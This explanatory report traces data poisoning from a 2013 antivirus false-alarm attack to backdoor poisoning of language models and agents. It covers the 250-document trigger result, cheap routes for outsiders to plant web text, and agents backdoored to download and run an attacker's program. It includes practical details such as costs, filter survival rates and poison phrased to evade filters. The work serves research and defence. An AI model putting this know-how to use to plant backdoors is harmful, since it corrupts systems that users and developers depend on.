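On 7 March 2013, Microsoft's antivirus software began to flag three harmless programs as malware: an installer for a Brother printer, an Epson service and a file utility. The false alarms affected hundreds of thousands of customers. In *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation*, Jia and Batchelder (2013), who worked at Microsoft, traced the alarms to hundreds of doctored files that had entered the company's automated systems a day earlier.

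Antivirus companies share suspicious files with each other, partly through VirusTotal, a service that scans a file with many companies' products. Batchelder and Jia's 2013 slides, *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks*, report that between 6 March and 12 April someone anonymously sent VirusTotal about 300 clean files with fragments of known malware signatures inserted into them. Microsoft's system misclassified such a file as disguised malware and generated a signature from a part that the attacker had not altered, so the signature also matched the original program.

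This was an allergy attack like the ones Chung and Mok had described seven years earlier. Microsoft already checked new signatures against large collections of clean files, a type of defence Chung and Mok had argued would not always be enough. It is unclear from the slides how much of the system was machine learning in the narrow sense, but like Autograph, it turned files from strangers into detection rules.

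From late April the attacker sent about 2,000 junk files, apparently to find signatures that would match both a junk file and a clean program. One of these nearly caused another false alarm. Batchelder and Jia suspected that somebody was learning the system's weaknesses so as to make it block a chosen victim's software later. They searched three months of records for such an attack and found six suspicious events, but nothing conclusive. Microsoft then began to detect doctored clean files automatically, and stopped counting other companies' detections as evidence that a file was malware.

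### Who sent the files?

In August 2015, Reuters published allegations by two unnamed former employees of the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky Lab that it had secretly doctored files for more than ten years to make rivals' products flag clean software. They also said its co-founder, Eugene Kaspersky, had ordered some of the attacks. Kaspersky Lab (2015) called the accusations "meritless and simply false". The former employees would not describe any specific attack in detail, and Reuters had no evidence linking the company to the printer incident.

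There is much better evidence that doctored files existed than of where they came from. A former technology chief of AVG, another antivirus company, told Reuters that waves of bad samples had arrived about four times a year for four years, until early 2013. Avast found a large range of doctored network drivers, and one of its executives suspected that they came from malware writers who wanted some fun. Kaspersky Lab said that it was itself a victim in November 2012, when an unknown party led it to flag files from the Chinese company Tencent and the gaming platform Steam.

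Kaspersky Lab did admit to a public experiment it ran in 2010. According to Reuters, it created ten harmless files (20 in the company's own statement) and told VirusTotal that it considered them malicious. Within a week and a half, as many as 14 companies had declared all ten dangerous, in effect copying Kaspersky Lab's flipped labels. The head of Dr.Web, its main Russian competitor, told Krebs on Security (2015) that both companies had experimented with ways to expose vendors who blindly accepted rivals' verdicts.

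### Text planted for language models

Developers first train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in huge collections of text, mostly from the public web. After this stage, called pretraining, they fine-tune the models on smaller, selected data to make them follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Anyone can publish a web page, so pretraining, like a honeypot, takes in data from strangers, but on a far larger scale.

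ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* cites a study that describes a coordinated attempt by the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts, to make AI models repeat propaganda. Later research found that popular chatbots cite websites associated with the network. These citations are harmful, but they don't prove that the models were poisoned, because a chatbot may find a page through a web search while answering a question, without any change to the model.

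Others want to make AI models worse to protest against companies that train on creative work without permission. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes activists discussing uploading corrupted information, and artists using a tool called Nightshade to alter their images almost invisibly. It gives no example of a commercial model that these efforts have damaged. Neither article documents a deployed language model that outsiders have corrupted through its training data.

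This report has little evidence on how companies rate the risk. In a May 2020 survey, practitioners reported a "dire need" for better protection of machine learning in industry, according to a summary hosted by the Swiss university EPFL. The summary covers attacks in general rather than poisoning alone, and the survey predates today's chatbots.

### Why a trigger needs so little data

Most experiments on poisoning language models involve a backdoor, which has no effect until the input contains a trigger, such as an odd string of characters. A backdoored model can therefore pass every test that doesn't include the trigger. Users would soon notice the effects of the dictionary attack on SpamBayes, by contrast, because it made the filter misclassify ordinary mail.

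The attacker can also choose a trigger that no honest document contains, so there are no honest examples to match. In Kearns and Li's setting, with the newsletter and the special offer, the adversary had to send as many mislabelled offers as there were honest ones.

SpamBayes's word scores illustrate the difference. With Robinson's suggested settings, a word that occurs in *k* attack messages and nowhere else gets a score of

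(*k* + 0.5) / (*k* + 1)

Ten messages raise it to 0.95, whether the training set has a thousand other messages or a million. But a word like "turbine", which also occurs in the firm's honest mail, takes twice as many attack messages if the training set doubles in size. Honest data similarly pulled back the centroid detector, so the attacker's share of the data limited how far it could move.

A language model is far more complicated than a table of word scores, so this is only an analogy. Still, it suggests that the poisoning fraction may be the wrong measure for backdoors.

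### 250 documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this directly. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, they trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. Developers usually give larger models more training text, so most of the models received about 20 tokens per parameter, though some of the smaller ones received half or double that amount. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text, and trained each combination of model size, amount of text and number of poisoned documents three times.

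Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then random tokens. The aim was to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues measured this by comparing the perplexity of the model's text with and without the trigger. Perplexity is higher for text that is harder to predict, and an increase of 50 meant noticeably garbled output.

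With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, about 420,000 in total, which gives these shares of the training data:

| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Share from 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

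The poisoned share of the training data fell by a factor of more than 20, but the attack worked about equally well. Earlier studies had assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share, such as 0.1%. For the largest model, 0.1% would have been about 155,000 documents of the length used in the attack.

In another experiment, Souly and colleagues continued pretraining a 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoning fraction from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. They found the same when they fine-tuned a model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

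These results are strong evidence against using a fixed percentage to judge how difficult such an attack is, but they do not establish 250 documents as a general threshold. The attack failed with 100 documents, and the researchers tried no number between 100 and 250. They also measured the gibberish backdoor right after pretraining, without the fine-tuning that a commercial model goes through. In the German experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor.

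ExecutiveGov reported that 250 documents could backdoor a model "of any size", which goes beyond the sizes tested. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) makes a similar objection. Producing gibberish is a much simpler behaviour than stealing data, and the largest model in the study was much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

### Could an outsider plant them?

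*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examined whether outsiders could tamper with data sets of this size, and found two weaknesses that affected ten popular ones. One is that some data sets are published as lists of web addresses, and the content at an address can change after the list is made and before somebody downloads it. Carlini and colleagues calculated that for $60 they could have replaced about 40,000 of the 400 million captioned images in LAION-400M, or 0.01%.

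The other weakness affects data sets built from periodic copies of sites that anyone can edit, such as Wikipedia. A false edit enters the data set if it is online when the copy is made, even if an editor removes it soon afterwards. According to Souly and colleagues, Carlini's group estimated that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text this way. Carlini's group warned the maintainers of all the affected data sets and suggested inexpensive defences.

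Most pretraining data comes from ordinary websites, and developers filter it heavily before use. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much text posted in public comments would survive this filtering. They simulated the comments on stored copies of web pages, so as not to harm real sites:

| Stage | Share that remains |
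|---|---|
| Web pages with a comment section | 3.4% |
| Comments still present after text extraction | 71.9% |
| Pages that pass the filters for language and quality | 5.5% |
| All stages combined | 0.13% |

At this rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the data. Graf and colleagues considered that feasible with automated posting. Their estimate relies on one public filtering system, and the large AI companies may use stricter ones. The estimate also leaves out protections against automated posting that are not visible in a stored page.

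The content of the planted text also matters. Some developers have another model rewrite web text before they train on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed gibberish poison, the type Souly and colleagues used, but preserved about two thirds of planted claims such as "Citroën is better than Renault".

The planted claims had little lasting effect, however. Graf and colleagues trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on text favouring one of two companies, without any trigger. When 0.1% of the tokens were poisoned, the largest model chose the favoured company 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. After ordinary fine-tuning, the difference was 2.6 points for the largest model and 7.4 points for the smallest.

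### Agents that run commands

An agent is a language model that carries out tasks, for example by running commands on the user's computer. A backdoor in an agent can do more damage than one that makes a model produce gibberish, but recent experiments suggest that planting it requires more poisoned data.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained three models from scratch on 100 billion tokens each, then turned them into agents using only clean data. The poison in the pretraining data was meant to make the finished agent download and run an attacker's program after a trigger. The researchers gave the agent 32 attempts at each prompt and counted the attack as a success if the agent issued the harmful command at least once.

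With 0.1% of the data poisoned and a trigger that could occur in a user's own request, the attack succeeded on 13% of prompts for the smallest model, 52% for the middle one and 93% for the largest, which had 4 billion parameters. On a single attempt, the largest model issued the command about half the time. On ordinary prompts, the poisoned models almost never issued it and performed about as well as clean models.

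A rare string used as the trigger worked on only 10.5% of prompts, which is surprising because it has no harmless uses that could weaken its link to the attack. The tasks may explain part of the gap between the two triggers. Prompts with the ordinary trigger asked for help setting up software, where downloading a program is a natural step, but the researchers excluded such requests when they tested the rare string.

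At 0.1%, the poison amounted to roughly 500,000 documents. With 250, the attack never succeeded at any of the three sizes. With 2,500, the largest model issued the command on 1.4% of prompts. Hu and colleagues also trained models of each size with 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare trigger:

| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Share of poison | Prompts on which the attack succeeded |
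|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 0.01% | 0.8% |

These three rows are not enough to show whether success depends on the number of documents or their share, because each row comes from a single training run. In the main experiment, three runs of the middle-sized model with the ordinary trigger gave results between 24% and 84%. The rows fit neither explanation, since the results would be similar if the number alone determined success, and the smallest model would be the most vulnerable if the share did.

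*SilentCall* (2026) gives clearer evidence about fine-tuning. It tested, in 161 runs, whether poisoned data could teach an agent with 4 billion parameters to make hidden calls to a software tool. The agent never learned the backdoor from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up 49% of the data, but it often did from about 1,000. Adding clean data did not prevent the backdoor, so the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share, as Souly and colleagues had found. However, the number needed was several times higher than 250.

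### When the share still matters

The poisoning fraction is still useful to know, even for backdoors. In the *SilentCall* experiments, clean examples taught the agent to behave normally when the trigger was absent. If poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the backdoor was no longer hidden. Researchers also still report the fraction. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that most earlier studies used 5% or less because they assumed an outside attacker has to avoid attention.

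For general damage, the share seems to be the right measure. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of the training text at random and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. If ε is the share of corrupted tokens, the relative increase in perplexity was approximately

Δ(ε) ≈ *C* · ε^*a*

where *C* and *a* are constants fitted to the results. Halder and colleagues proved that under smooth conditions *a* should be 2, so that doubling the share would quadruple the damage. The reason is that a well-trained model is near the minimum of its loss, where a small shift in its parameters does little harm. The fitted exponents were not whole numbers, though, and they changed with model size and training time. The researchers found a possible explanation in a simplified regression problem with many rare, extreme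 values, but for language models it remains a hypothesis.

More clean text can therefore dilute general damage but may not remove a backdoor. A developer who relies on filtering would have to find nearly all of the poisoned documents, which may be a few hundred among hundreds of millions. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the most effective documents stated the harmful rule as a fact in ordinary-looking prose, so a filter would have little to recognise. They thought checking an agent's commands before they run was more practical, since the attack has to end in a harmful command whatever the trigger.
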